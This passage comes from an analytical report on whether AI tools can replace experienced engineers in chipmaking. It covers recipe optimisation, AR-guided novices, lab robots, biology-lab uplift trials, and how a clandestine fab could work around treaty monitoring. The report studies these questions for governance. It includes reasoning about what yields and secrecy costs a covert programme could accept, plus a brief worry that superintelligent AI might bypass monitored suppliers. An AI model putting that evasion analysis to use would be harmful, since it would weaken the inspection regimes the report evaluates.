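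Researchers at the Japanese telecoms company NTT have found a way around this problem, at least for one film. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how they made gallium oxide, a material for power electronics, by sputtering, which knocks atoms off a block of material so that they land on a wafer. They used Bayesian optimisation to choose the temperature, the power and the flows of argon and oxygen. After each run, a computer calculated the film's disorder from how it absorbed light.

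The system reached its lowest disorder, 182 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt), on the 56th of 66 runs. The previous best for a sputtered film of this kind was 280 meV. The researchers confirmed the result by repeating the recipe, which gave 184 meV.

They then trained another model on the results to find out how each setting affected the film. The four settings acted almost independently, except that the best temperature depended on the oxygen flow. This led to a simple rule of tuning each setting separately and then adjusting temperature and oxygen together. With five values for each setting, trying every combination would take 625 runs, but following the rule would take about 45. People who followed the rule reached 163 meV, better than the machine's best result.

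The people had an advantage, because the machine had already run the experiments behind the rule. But the study shows that AI can make process knowledge explicit. Nobody first had to spend years developing a feel for the growth equipment, and a beginner could follow the rule. Wakabayashi and colleagues also found that the best conditions worked unchanged for growing the film on a different kind of wafer.

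These were real films on real wafers, and the system needed no data from an existing plant. But it had a quick measurement of quality after every run, a large advantage that is missing in process steps whose faults show up only much later. The rule covers only one film on one machine, and somebody would have to check it on another.

### Tracing faults without a plant's history

Testing whether AI can find the cause of a fault is hard, because somebody has to know the real cause to mark the answer. Two chipmakers have worked on this.

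In *WaferSAGE*, Xu and Lian (2026) of the Chinese contract chipmaker Huahong Grace trained a small model to answer questions about wafer maps, which show where on a wafer the dies have failed. The questions covered the pattern of failures and its likely cause. Another AI model marked the answers, and the small model averaged 6.5 out of ten, compared with 7.1 for Google's much larger Gemini 3 Flash.

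The reference answers also came from Gemini 3 Flash, though people checked them. This probably favoured Gemini. Nobody had traced each fault to the machine responsible, so a high mark showed agreement with a plausible explanation. The maps came from public collections, so the work required no new wafers and little private data.

A newcomer could already get this kind of help, since the literature links a ring of dead dies to an uneven film and a language model can explain the link. But the wafer map doesn't show which of several machines laid down the film. Finding that out requires knowing which machines the wafer went through and how they were running at the time.

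*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes an assistant for engineers who investigate chip failures at Infineon, a German chipmaker. This assistant does have access to the company's history. It searches records of past investigations and the internal wiki, then suggests causes or further tests. Another language model scored its answers to 15 questions against reference answers, and the best version of the assistant averaged 3.6 out of 5.

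Those scores are out of date, because the assistant used Mixtral and Llama 3, which are much weaker than current models. Retrieving relevant documents improved its answers, but extra tools that made it reason step by step about causes gave no consistent benefit. In early trials, the clarity of the question and the availability of the information mattered more than the assistant's design. A stronger model would presumably reason better, but a new plant has no past investigations for it to search, so it would have to rely on general knowledge until the plant had investigated some failures of its own.

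### Can broad knowledge make up for scarce data?

One view is that AI can now substitute for most of an engineer's experience. Experienced engineers know where to start and how to interpret a strange result. A language model has broader knowledge of the literature than any one engineer, and it can examine every sensor reading in a plant, while people look at only a few. The deposition agents needed about as many experiments as people do. General knowledge also helped calibrate the etching simulator when there was hardly any data. If models keep improving, a few beginners with a good assistant might learn as quickly as an experienced team.

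Banad and Sharif (2026), in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing*, argue against relying on ever larger models. Good process data is scarce, and companies rarely share it. It also goes out of date, because a process behaves differently whenever someone changes a chamber, a machine or a consumable part. A language model may suggest a step that the plant's machines can't perform. Recipes also need to be more accurate than generated images, because a recipe that is 95% physically valid still produces scrap.

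That last point applies more to production than to learning, because engineers can learn from a bad recipe in an experiment even though it ruins a wafer. Banad and Sharif are also arguing for their own preferred solution, building the laws of physics into the models, and they offer arguments more than new measurements. But Kanarik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their experiment. They expect even a well-informed algorithm to need fresh data from the machine close to the target, because the settings interact in such complicated ways there.

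The etching simulator gives some support to both sides. Although it contained a great deal of general physics, its predictions were useless until the researchers added measurements from their own machine, but they needed only about ten. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many local experiments are still needed after AI has helped as much as it can. A lack of experience would be a modest obstacle if each recipe usually needs about ten, but beginners would still face years of work if it usually needs hundreds.

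AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but this doesn't settle whether they can adjust an etching machine without experienced engineers. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with near certainty, so an AI system can make an enormous number of failed attempts at little cost. A million failed attempts in Lam's game would have cost at least a billion dollars. Measurements from real wafers are also noisy, and sometimes arrive weeks after the experiment began. Better reasoning should help AI choose more informative experiments, but somebody still has to run them.

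Much of this research uses a simulator because it makes the AI's answers quick and easy to check. But the AI then learns how the simulator behaves, which is useful only where the simulator matches the plant.

AI looks more promising for simple chips on an old node, because a language model can draw on a fuller literature at the start and looser tolerances leave less fine-tuning to do. For a frontier process, a model would give less guidance on where to begin, and finishing would take more local data.

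None of these studies measured how much an AI assistant helps beginners. Lam's game included three people with no relevant experience, but they had no AI help, and the deposition agents worked on their own. A fair test would give the same real process to beginners with an assistant, beginners without one and experienced engineers, and count the wafers each group used.

### From one step to a whole flow

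In every recipe search described here, somebody had already decided what a good result was. The players in Lam's game knew how wide and deep the hole should be. In a new plant, somebody has to work that out, and the answer depends on the neighbouring steps. A hole that is perfect by itself may be too narrow at the bottom for the next machine to fill with metal.

The cost of finding individual recipes would probably not stop a serious programme. If a flow had 100 steps, each as demanding as Lam's etch, the best engineer would spend $10.5 million on them, and an engineer working with an algorithm would spend $5.2 million. Most steps are easier than that, and a newcomer could start with published recipes for many of them.

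It is harder to estimate how much work process integration would take. A flow of 100 steps contains 4,950 pairs of steps that could affect each other. Most pairs don't matter, and textbooks describe many of those that do, so a beginner could learn about them from a language model. Others depend on the plant's own machines and would not appear in any published source.

Speed is also a problem. The deposition agents took three to six rounds of experiments to set two dose times for their easiest process, and they saw the result of each round immediately. If each round had required finished wafers and taken six weeks, the same search would have taken four to eight months. Experienced integration engineers avoid much of this delay with short-loop experiments. An AI assistant might learn to suggest such experiments, but none of these studies tested this.

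## Can AI supply the hands-on skill?

With AI guidance, beginners in a university cleanroom have run single chipmaking machines about as well as experts. But in the largest controlled trial of AI help for laboratory novices, people with AI were no more likely to finish the whole job than people who had only the internet. The cleanroom system had the big advantage of a recording of an expert doing the same task.

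The recipe searches in the previous section relied on machines that ran as set. Keeping them that way takes a technician who can clean a chamber without scratching it and notice a rattling pump or a new stain that no sensor records. Some of this skill is what Collins calls somatic knowledge, so even a perfect recipe would not supply it.

### What people still do by hand

Large modern fabs have already automated the most obvious manual job, moving wafers. Overhead vehicles carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and a robot at each machine loads the wafers, so people rarely touch them.

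The manual work that remains is mostly maintenance and recovery from faults. Technicians open a machine, replace worn parts, clean it, close it and check that it behaves as it did before. If a robot drops a wafer inside a chamber, someone has to find the pieces. These jobs are hard to automate because they differ each time and a machine's designers can't foresee every way it will break.

Most studies of AI and manual skill have looked at beginners or robots handling samples. Those skills matter more in older plants, where people load many of the machines by hand, than in modern ones.

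### Goggles that follow the wearer's steps

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, describe a system called APEX, which they tested in a cleanroom at Harvard. The user wears mixed-reality goggles that overlay instructions on the real room. The goggles send video to four AI agents that use Google's Gemini models.

The first agent turns the user's goal into a written procedure for each machine. The second describes what each video frame shows, including the equipment, its readings and what the user's hands are doing. The third tracks which step the user has reached, and moves to the next only when it has found evidence of all three smaller actions that make up the current one. The fourth keeps a log, compares the user's actions with the procedure, and displays a warning or the next instruction.

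The log matters because a single picture can be ambiguous. Someone holding a wafer beside an open machine may be loading or unloading it. APEX identified the current step 51% more accurately than general models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano, but those models received only one frame and a list of the steps. A stronger model with the same log might have done as well as APEX.

APEX also relies on experts' examples to guide beginners. Lin and colleagues recorded experienced users from a first-person view, sometimes tracking their hands and eyes too, and matched the recordings to the steps of each procedure.

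The researchers compared experts, novices with APEX and novices with only an operating manual. The first task was to run an etching machine, from loading the sample to letting air back into the chamber. Novices with APEX matched a typical experienced user within one session. Novices with only the manual hesitated and did steps in the wrong order, and some had not started by the time an expert would have finished.

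The second task was spin-coating, in which a machine spins a wafer so that a liquid spreads into an even film. Novices with APEX got the thickness right on the first attempt. Those without it either failed to make a continuous film or missed the target thickness by a wide margin. In the third task, lithography, novices with APEX printed patterns comparable to an expert's, while the others printed distorted patterns or didn't finish.

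These differences are large, but the study is weak evidence of how much the AI contributed. Lin and colleagues don't say how many people took part or whether they assigned novices to groups at random. Five of the researchers work for the company that developed the goggle software. The manual was also a poor comparison, since most beginners in a university cleanroom learn from a person. A better test would have given the other novices the same expert videos, or an hour with a technician.

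APEX can also warn people about mistakes. When one user entered 100 watts for 10 seconds instead of 50 watts for 30 seconds, the system flagged it. Across four kinds of staged error on the etching machine, such as opening the chamber too early, its accuracy averaged 96%.

Warnings like these could help a lot in a long process. If a novice makes a ruinous mistake at one step in 20, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is about 0.6%. If the goggles caught 96% of those mistakes in time, the chance would rise to 82%. However, APEX finds mistakes by comparing actions with a procedure, so it can catch a wrong power setting but would probably miss a problem that the procedure doesn't mention, such as a worn seal. In the study's one example of a repair, the user fixed a simple vacuum fault in a spin-coater by resetting the machine and repositioning the wafer holder.

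### How close is this to making a chip?

Lin and colleagues used APEX to make a complete device, a soft probe that records signals from the brain. Rubber-like materials are hard to use in a cleanroom because the usual solvents make them swell or dissolve. APEX proposed making the top layer separately and floating it into place. When this layer was too difficult to transfer, APEX suggested carrying it on a different kind of rubber. The finished probes recorded the activity of single neurons in mice.

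This was a real manufacturing problem, and part of the solution came from watching an attempt fail. But the probes are metal wires and electrodes between layers of rubber a few micrometres thick. They contain no transistors and have far fewer layers than even a simple chip. The paper doesn't report a yield.

The eight steps of the etching task, such as pumping air out of the chamber and setting the power, together made up a single step of a process flow. APEX therefore helped beginners perform individual process steps, but nobody has shown that it can help them make hundreds of such steps work together.

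### When AI runs the equipment itself

Another way to manage without skilled hands is to let AI control the machines, which is easiest where people already operate them remotely. In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on an X-ray microscope at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Scientists normally operate the microscope by computer because nobody can enter the room while the beam is on.

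The agents had three tasks, and each model tried each task four times. The easiest was to turn a short request into the right scanning command. The hardest was to compare two kinds of image, choose a bright particle that stood apart from the others, and move the beam to it. OpenAI's o3 was the only model that handled the image comparison consistently. GPT-4o followed written instructions well but struggled to read positions from the axes of an image.

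People had written the scanning commands in advance and told the agents what to look for in the images. The agents could also store corrections from users and apply them later, which is the "learning on the job" in the title. These corrections made the agents better at choosing commands but hardly improved their reading of images, so for this kind of work, a human expert's explanation did little to make up for poor visual ability.

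Better tools can help AI with the visual part of this work. In *Domain advantage in two-dimensional quantum-device design with multi-modal agentic harness*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to design tiny electrical devices around irregular flakes of material. GPT-5.5 produced an acceptable design in 14 of 18 cases when the researchers supplied the outlines of the flakes, but in none when it had to find the outlines in microscope images.

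The researchers then built a set of tools modelled on how people do the job. The model marks a point inside a flake, other software proposes outlines, and the model chooses between them. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 24% of all tasks with ordinary tools and 81% with the new ones, though runs with the new tools took about five times as long and cost seven times as much. The model had therefore struggled partly because it lacked suitable tools, but somebody who knew the job had to build them.

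The most ambitious robot is a small automated laboratory from Princeton, described in *Qumus* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It makes graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, by repeatedly peeling graphite with sticky tape. The work is fiddly and depends heavily on experience. *Advances and opportunities for automated robotic preparation of 2D materials* (2026) reports that an earlier robot built a stack of 29 layers of graphene and an insulator, but a person had to confirm the position of every layer.

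Qumus needed no such confirmation. Shi and colleagues ran it five times with each of six language models, and it produced graphene with all six. They report reliability only as a score relative to the best model, not as a success rate. In a harder test, they erased the system's records and asked for an unusually large flake. Qumus succeeded on the fifth run, after more than four hours of changing the temperature, the timing and the way it peeled the tape.

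The robot also recovered from some faults. A researcher removed a chip mid-experiment without telling the system. Qumus detected that the chip was missing and made another, but then mislabelled the material and found nothing. It detected that the run had failed, started again and finished the job. This is a basic form of the fault recovery that fabs need, though the robot only had to start again with a cheap new chip and didn't have to repair anything.

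Qumus assembled a graphene transistor in about 90 minutes, completing 30 steps and making 18 decisions without human help. But people had already made the metal contacts using lithography, etching and deposition, the skills that matter most in a fab. The graphene flakes were already in storage, and people had supplied the crystals. Shi and colleagues show a microscope image of the transistor but report no electrical test.

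The AI also controlled the robot only by combining operations from a fixed set that people had written, such as moving an arm or switching on a vacuum. This made the system more reliable, but it also means the engineers who built Qumus had already solved much of the physical problem. Somebody who bought a copy would get the benefit of those engineers' skill, much as biologists benefit from the skill of the engineers who designed their PCR machines.

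### What happened when novices had AI help

No randomised trial has tested AI help for beginners in a fab. The closest evidence comes from biology laboratories, where people also follow long procedures and can ruin a sample without noticing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI available between June and August 2025. Each participant worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

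The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The AI group did better at one of the three, growing cells, with a success rate of 69% against 55%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and that difference was significant.

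AI also seemed to help people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

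So many people failed that the trial had little power to detect an effect on the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish, so they overestimated both how much AI would help and how well novices would do.

Two smaller laboratory trials were even less conclusive. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of AI uplift, a 2025 trial with eight people found no evidence that AI helped. The results of another, with five people in each group, leaned in favour of AI, but the trial was too small to settle the question.

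AI helps novices much more when they work only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on such tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The models were about as old as those in the laboratory trial.

| Task | Novices in the study | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tasks on a computer | 57 | About 5% | Over 17% |
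| Growing cells in a laboratory | 153 | 55% | 69% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The first row measures accuracy and the others measure completion, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

### Why good answers did not become good bench work

By early 2025, AI was very good at answering questions about laboratory problems. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But models like o3 did little measurable good in helping novices complete laboratory work.

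One explanation is that novices can't use good answers. Experts write the test questions and include the details that matter, whereas a novice may not know which details to mention. An expert can also recognise a bad answer and ask again. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. They also found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so the assistant had only their descriptions of what had gone wrong.

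Another explanation is that text is a bad way to teach physical skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how firmly to hold something or what a healthy sample looks like. APEX combines such demonstrations with an assistant that can see what the user is doing, which may be why its novices did so much better.

But poor manual skill was only part of the novices' problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed this in one task, where people with AI chose their materials sooner but were no quicker to choose the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the same problems. Repeating the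 trial today might therefore reveal a larger benefit, although nobody has shown that it would.

The cell-growing result also suggests that physical skill can be a lower barrier than people assume. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, because it depends on careful handling and on judging samples by eye. More than half of the people without AI still learned to do it, given eight weeks of practice and unlimited attempts.

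Even trained scientists seem to get less help from AI at the bench than at a desk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes a similar gap in tests with atomic-force microscopes, which trace a surface with a fine tip. Models that were good at answering questions about the subject did not reliably run the experiments well.

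Some developers now test models on messier experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. Earlier tests often used images chosen for scientific papers, and those images tend to be clear. Real lab work and new fabs both produce ambiguous images and failed experiments.

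The warning about question-answering tests probably applies to chipmaking too. A high score on a test of semiconductor knowledge shows that a model can explain an etching fault to someone who describes it properly, but not that a beginner would notice the fault, describe it well or fix it without causing another.

The size of the benefit is much harder to extrapolate to a fab. Fab machines measure far more than laboratory bench equipment does, and an assistant could read those measurements directly instead of relying on a novice's description. A new fab would also hire people with some technical background, let them work together and give them years instead of weeks. On the other hand, the trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to install or repair equipment, the work that most requires hands-on skill in a fab.

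### Could guided novices replace technicians?

Lin and colleagues suggest that systems like APEX could cut the time needed to learn cleanroom skills from months or years to hours. If they are right, a newcomer to chipmaking might need only a few experts, or none, and could equip its other workers with the goggles these systems use.

However, APEX passed on the skill of experts who had been filmed doing each task well, and it's unclear how well it would have guided beginners without those recordings. Qumus, whose basic movements came from engineers, and the tools that helped AI read microscope images also relied on human skill.

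This reply is correct but doesn't protect much on its own, because an expert has to record a task only once, and any number of beginners can then use the recording, even after the expert has left. Some university cleanrooms already publish training videos for common machines, and the Chinese EUV project films its own workers as they practise. When APEX has no procedure for a task, it can write one from published documents, although Lin and colleagues didn't test novices on such procedures separately.

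Recordings work best for jobs that people do often and in the same way, such as loading a wafer or coating it with resist, but modern fabs have already automated many of those jobs. Recordings are much less helpful with rare faults. If a machine has a particular fault once a year on average, a month of filming has only about an 8% chance of capturing it. A company that filmed 100 such machines for a month would capture about eight cases. The machine makers, whose engineers visit many fabs, could build a good library of these recordings, but a newcomer with one machine of each type could not.

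An assistant might still work out an unfamiliar fault from the manual and general engineering knowledge, as a good technician does. Current models are probably much better at this than the ones in the 2025 trial, but they would depend on what the beginner could show them. A camera can show a cracked part, but it can't easily show that a bolt feels too loose or that someone has left a fingerprint on a surface they have just closed up.

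Beginners would also have to practise on the equipment they were trying to keep running. The novices growing cells could throw away a failed sample and start again the next day, but a novice who damages a chamber during a repair may disable the fab's only machine for that step until a new part arrives. AI guidance could replace much of the routine skill in a cleanroom fairly soon, but a new fab would still have good reason to hire a few people who had repaired the same kinds of machines before.

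## How would secrecy and small size change the picture, and how far can monitoring rely on it?

Secrecy would slow nearly every way of learning to make chips, but a clandestine fab could accept yields that would bankrupt a company. That tolerance for low yields probably matters more than the slower learning for simple chips on an old node, but not for frontier accelerators. Even with frontier accelerators, a lack of equipment would stop most newcomers before a lack of know-how did. Inspectors therefore gain time when a secret fab lacks know-how, but how much that time helps depends on what else they are monitoring.

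### What secrecy costs a learner

A secret fab might have to do without the machine makers' field engineers, whose help even experienced fabs value. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that gaps in the rules on servicing have let Chinese fabs maintain restricted machines.

Suppose a small fab has 50 machines, each the only one of its kind, and each breaks down once a year. If a visiting engineer can fix a fault in two days, all 50 machines are working about three-quarters of the time. If the fab's own staff take three weeks, about three machines are out of action on an average day, and all 50 are working only 6% of the time. Wafers can still move through the other machines, but they soon queue at the broken ones, and every learning cycle gets longer.

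A small plant also learns less from each experiment because it has fewer wafers to spare. A batch of 24 wafers could reliably reveal a yield difference of about 13 points between two recipes, but with a batch of 12 the difference would have to be about 18 points. Engineers would still notice a repair that doubled a very low yield, but they would miss most of the smaller gains that follow.

Recruitment is harder in secret because the employer can't advertise, and many good engineers would refuse to break the law or a treaty. Scher and Thiergart say that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. They suggest checking that these people are not working on covert projects, though they admit that tracking people raises problems of privacy and sovereignty. Their range looks too low for everyone who could contribute,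 since SMIC alone had more than 2,000 engineers on its new processes, but it is more plausible for the people who could lead such work. Many more people have the skills for old nodes, so tracking them all would be impractical.

A treaty might even add to the pool of available engineers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting AI chip production at any plant that inspectors can't monitor. Some of that plant's engineers would then need new jobs.

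Secret programmes often divide their staff into teams that know little about each other's work. This is especially damaging in a fab, where process integration depends on people comparing what they see at different steps. If four teams each ran 25 steps of a 100-step flow and couldn't share their findings, about three-quarters of the pairs of steps that could affect each other would be split between teams. The damage would be smaller if each team ran consecutive steps, because neighbouring steps affect each other most. But the faults that take longest to trace often start in one part of the plant and appear in another.

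These handicaps multiply. The plant in the earlier illustration, which removed 20% of its remaining defects every six weeks, needed about 15 months to cut its defect density (D) from 10 to 1 per square centimetre, and 2.4 years to reach 0.1. A secret plant that removed 10% every twelve weeks would need about five years to reach 1 and ten years to reach 0.1. The rates are invented, but they show how two moderate handicaps can make learning about four times as slow.

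A state that already had a chip industry would avoid most of these costs, and it could order its engineers to stay silent.

### What a clandestine fab can live with

A secret fab that learns slowly may not need to learn very much. A 150 mm wafer, an older size than the 300 mm used in modern fabs, holds roughly 1,600 dies of 0.1 square centimetres each. At a defect density (D) of 10 per square centimetre, which no company would tolerate, the Poisson model gives a yield of 37%, or about 590 dies without a random defect. The table compares this with larger dies at the same defect density.

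| Die area (cm²) | Dies per wafer | Working dies if defects are evenly spread (Poisson) | Working dies if defects cluster (negative binomial, α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 590 per wafer | 710 per wafer |
| 1 | 140 | 1 in about 160 wafers | 4 per wafer |
| 8 | 12 | None | 1 in about 140 wafers |

A programme that wanted 500 small chips could therefore get them from one wafer, and could afford to pay a lot for it. Even if the wafer cost $100,000 to process, each working chip would cost about $170. The same plant would be useless for making dies as large as an AI accelerator, and its yield of one-square-centimetre dies would depend almost entirely on how its defects were distributed.

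These numbers cover only random defects, so they apply only once a plant gets every step roughly right. For simple chips, most of the know-how is needed to reach that point. Companies then spend years raising the yield, but a secret programme could mostly skip that work.

Some of the 590 chips would also fail soon after passing their first test. For example, a wire may have a narrow spot that overheats and breaks after a week of use, or an insulating film may have a thin patch that gradually breaks down. Companies find many of these weak chips through "burn-in", running them hot and at a raised voltage before selling them.

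Dirty plants tend to produce more weak chips, because the particles and flaws that kill some dies only damage others. Suppose there is one such weak spot for every 50 defects that kill a chip. At a D of 10, about 2% of the small dies would have one, so about 12 of the 590 chips would fail early. A programme that used its chips one at a time could replace them, but a machine that needed 100 chips working together would have only a 13% chance of getting through this early period without a failure. Poor reliability is therefore a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to make up for low-performance chips by using many of them.

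Early failures also slow learning, because engineers may not find out about a weak wire until the chip has been in use for weeks. By then the fab may have changed the recipe several times.

### What small fabs have shown in the open

Several groups are openly trying to make chips in much smaller plants. They have all the help that a secret fab would lack, so their progress gives a rough idea of the best a small plant can do today.

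The most prominent is Fab2, an American company called Atomic Semi until July 2026. Its founders are Jim Keller, a well-known processor designer, and Sam Zeloof, who started making chips in a garage as a teenager. Clarke's *Garage chipmaker forms startup with processor veteran* reports that Zeloof's home-made equipment could produce chips with more than 1,000 transistors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*, Zeloof also made features as small as roughly 300 nm.

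Zeloof's chips are good evidence that a lack of know-how doesn't prevent a capable beginner from making a very simple chip, but much weaker evidence about more complex ones. A modern AI accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, and printing a 300 nm line is much easier than making a large circuit out of such lines. Zeloof also worked in public, posting videos on YouTube, so he could get advice from anyone interested.

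Fab2 designs and builds all its own machines, down to the pumps and valves, and plans to mass-produce complete small fabs in a plant it calls a "fab fab". Its machines draw each pattern directly with an electron beam instead of projecting light through a photomask, and the company hopes to produce prototypes within hours. But drawing is slow. According to Tom's Hardware, one patterning step on a small chip can take far longer than an EUV machine needs for an entire 300 mm wafer.

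If Fab2 achieves its target, the short wait could greatly speed up learning. A plant that needed 21 learning cycles would finish them in three weeks at one cycle a day, compared with 2.4 years at one every six weeks. However, each cycle would produce only a few chips, enough to show that a step has failed completely but too few to measure most changes in yield. Fast prototypes would therefore help most at the beginning, when the faults are large. This is also the stage that matters most to someone who wants only a few simple chips.

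The mass-produced fabs are still a plan. Fab2 had around 84 employees in May 2026 and has three sites with a combined area of 175,000 square feet (about 16,000 square metres). According to the job-listings site Simplify, a weak source, the company raised $500 million in September 2026 but had not disclosed any yields, revenue or fab deliveries. After four years with skilled people and open access to suppliers, it has not yet shown publicly that its small fabs can make chips reliably.

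Researchers at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research organisation, designed Minimal Fab, a set of machines, each about 30 cm wide, that process wafers half an inch (12.5 mm) across. Each wafer travels in a sealed carrier, so the machines don't have to be in a conventional cleanroom. Companies can buy the machines, and researchers have used them to make working transistors and simple circuits. The larger goal was a production line that cost about a thousandth as much as a giant fab, for customers who need small numbers of many different chips. Minimal Fab has not become a common way to make commercial chips.

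Tiny wafers are cheap to ruin, but each provides little information. A half-inch wafer holds about seven dies of 0.1 square centimetres. To detect a rise in yield from 50% to 55%, an engineer would need nearly 300 of these wafers for each recipe, or about 80 wafers that hold 100 dies each, assuming yield varies equally between wafers in both cases. Minimal Fab is therefore better suited to making a few chips with a known process than to perfecting a new one.

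A third small-fab maker, the American company InchFab, says its machines can do many of the standard steps, including lithography and measurement. In TechRadar's *Just imagine what could get done*, the company argues that small size makes some of the engineering easier because pumps, valves and gas controls have less volume to manage. InchFab is describing its own product, but the point is reasonable for single steps. Process integration doesn't become simpler in the same way, since a small wafer may need just as many steps as a large one.

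If any of these companies succeeds, a buyer could get a good deal of know-how along with the machines. That would make simple chips easier for newcomers to make, including those with bad intentions. The few sellers would also know where their machines had gone, at least at first. Someone who bought such a fab for a hidden plant would need less tacit knowledge but would leave a record of the purchase.

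### Why governance writers doubt that anyone could hide a frontier fab

Most writers on AI governance who discuss the question think nobody could secretly make frontier chips in the near future, but their arguments rely surprisingly little on know-how.

Scher and Thiergart think that building a chip supply chain in secret would be very difficult, and that international rules and whistleblower protections together might be enough to expose an attempt. They also expect that tracking EUV machines and other critical equipment could prevent covert production for years. These arguments are about equipment and visibility. On know-how, they argue only that there are few experts and that a country would find it very hard to build a state-of-the-art chip industry without them.

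They describe their estimates of what is feasible as quick and preliminary, and they assume governments would be as determined as the United States was after the September 11, 2001 attacks. They also worry that superintelligent AI might invent new ways to make chips that bypass the monitored suppliers.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues describes the supply chain as hard to replicate in secret. It supports this by listing bottlenecks, such as the single maker of EUV machines, so the argument is again mostly about equipment. The draft also acknowledges that China has its own emerging supply chain.

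The treaty's rules reflect this concern with equipment. Member countries could normally sell AI chips to each other, but the whole Executive Council would have to approve any sale of the machines that make them. The council would initially consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about machines because AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas a fab can keep producing new ones for much longer. A country might join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave.

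The draft treaty counts a chip as "advanced" only if its process is at the 28 nm node or better, and it defines AI chips as a subset of advanced chips. A plant working at 180 nm would apparently fall outside the main controls. This cutoff is sensible as long as dangerous AI needs modern chips, but the treaty offers little protection at the nodes where know-how is easiest to get.

Koopmanschap and Barten make the clearest claim about hidden fabs. They say a covert fab can't produce frontier AI chips today because it would be too complex and too large. They expect this to remain true for some years, but not once dangerous AI needs far less computing power. Size matters because a large plant is easier to spot. "Complexity" presumably includes know-how, but they don't separate know-how from the difficulty of getting the machines.

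They also argue that inspectors would lose track of data centres before fabs, because a fab would still be larger and easier to find than a data centre with enough chips to break a treaty's rules. They suggest that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, but may miss smaller ones.

Barnett considers whether a new manufacturing method could make AI chips without a giant plant. He calls this speculative and unlikely in the near term, because chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed and new processes have taken decades to mature. This argument against a new method relies on know-how more than the other arguments do, because the obstacle is the time needed to learn to make an unfamiliar method work. AI that could speed up research would also weaken it the most. The electron-beam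 machines at Fab2 are an early attempt at making chips without a giant plant, but they are far too slow to produce accelerators in quantity.

Evidence from China supports the emphasis on equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes SMIC's inability to move beyond 7 nm to export controls on chipmaking machines. If these controls can hold back a company with thousands of experienced engineers, a small secret group would probably run into the same obstacle long before its inexperience became decisive.

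### Would a cheat bother with a fab?

Anyone who wants AI chips in secret can get existing chips more easily than make new ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had taken chips to China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

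A clandestine fab could hardly compete with that. Suppose it somehow had all the right equipment and processed 100 wafers a week, with 60 large dies on each wafer, and one die in 25 worked. If each working die became one H100-equivalent, the fab would make about 12,500 H100-equivalents a year and would need more than 50 years to match the median estimate.

This may be why the best-known modelling of covert AI projects concentrates on diversion. The AI Futures Project, the research group that proposed Plan A in its scenario *AI 2040*, also published a supplement on covert projects. The supplement, quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the agreement, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate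 was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody would detect the chips later.

That estimate depends on how well countries track existing chips. Missing know-how doesn't affect it, because diverted chips already work. The estimate is also very uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and lists the subject as a priority for further work.

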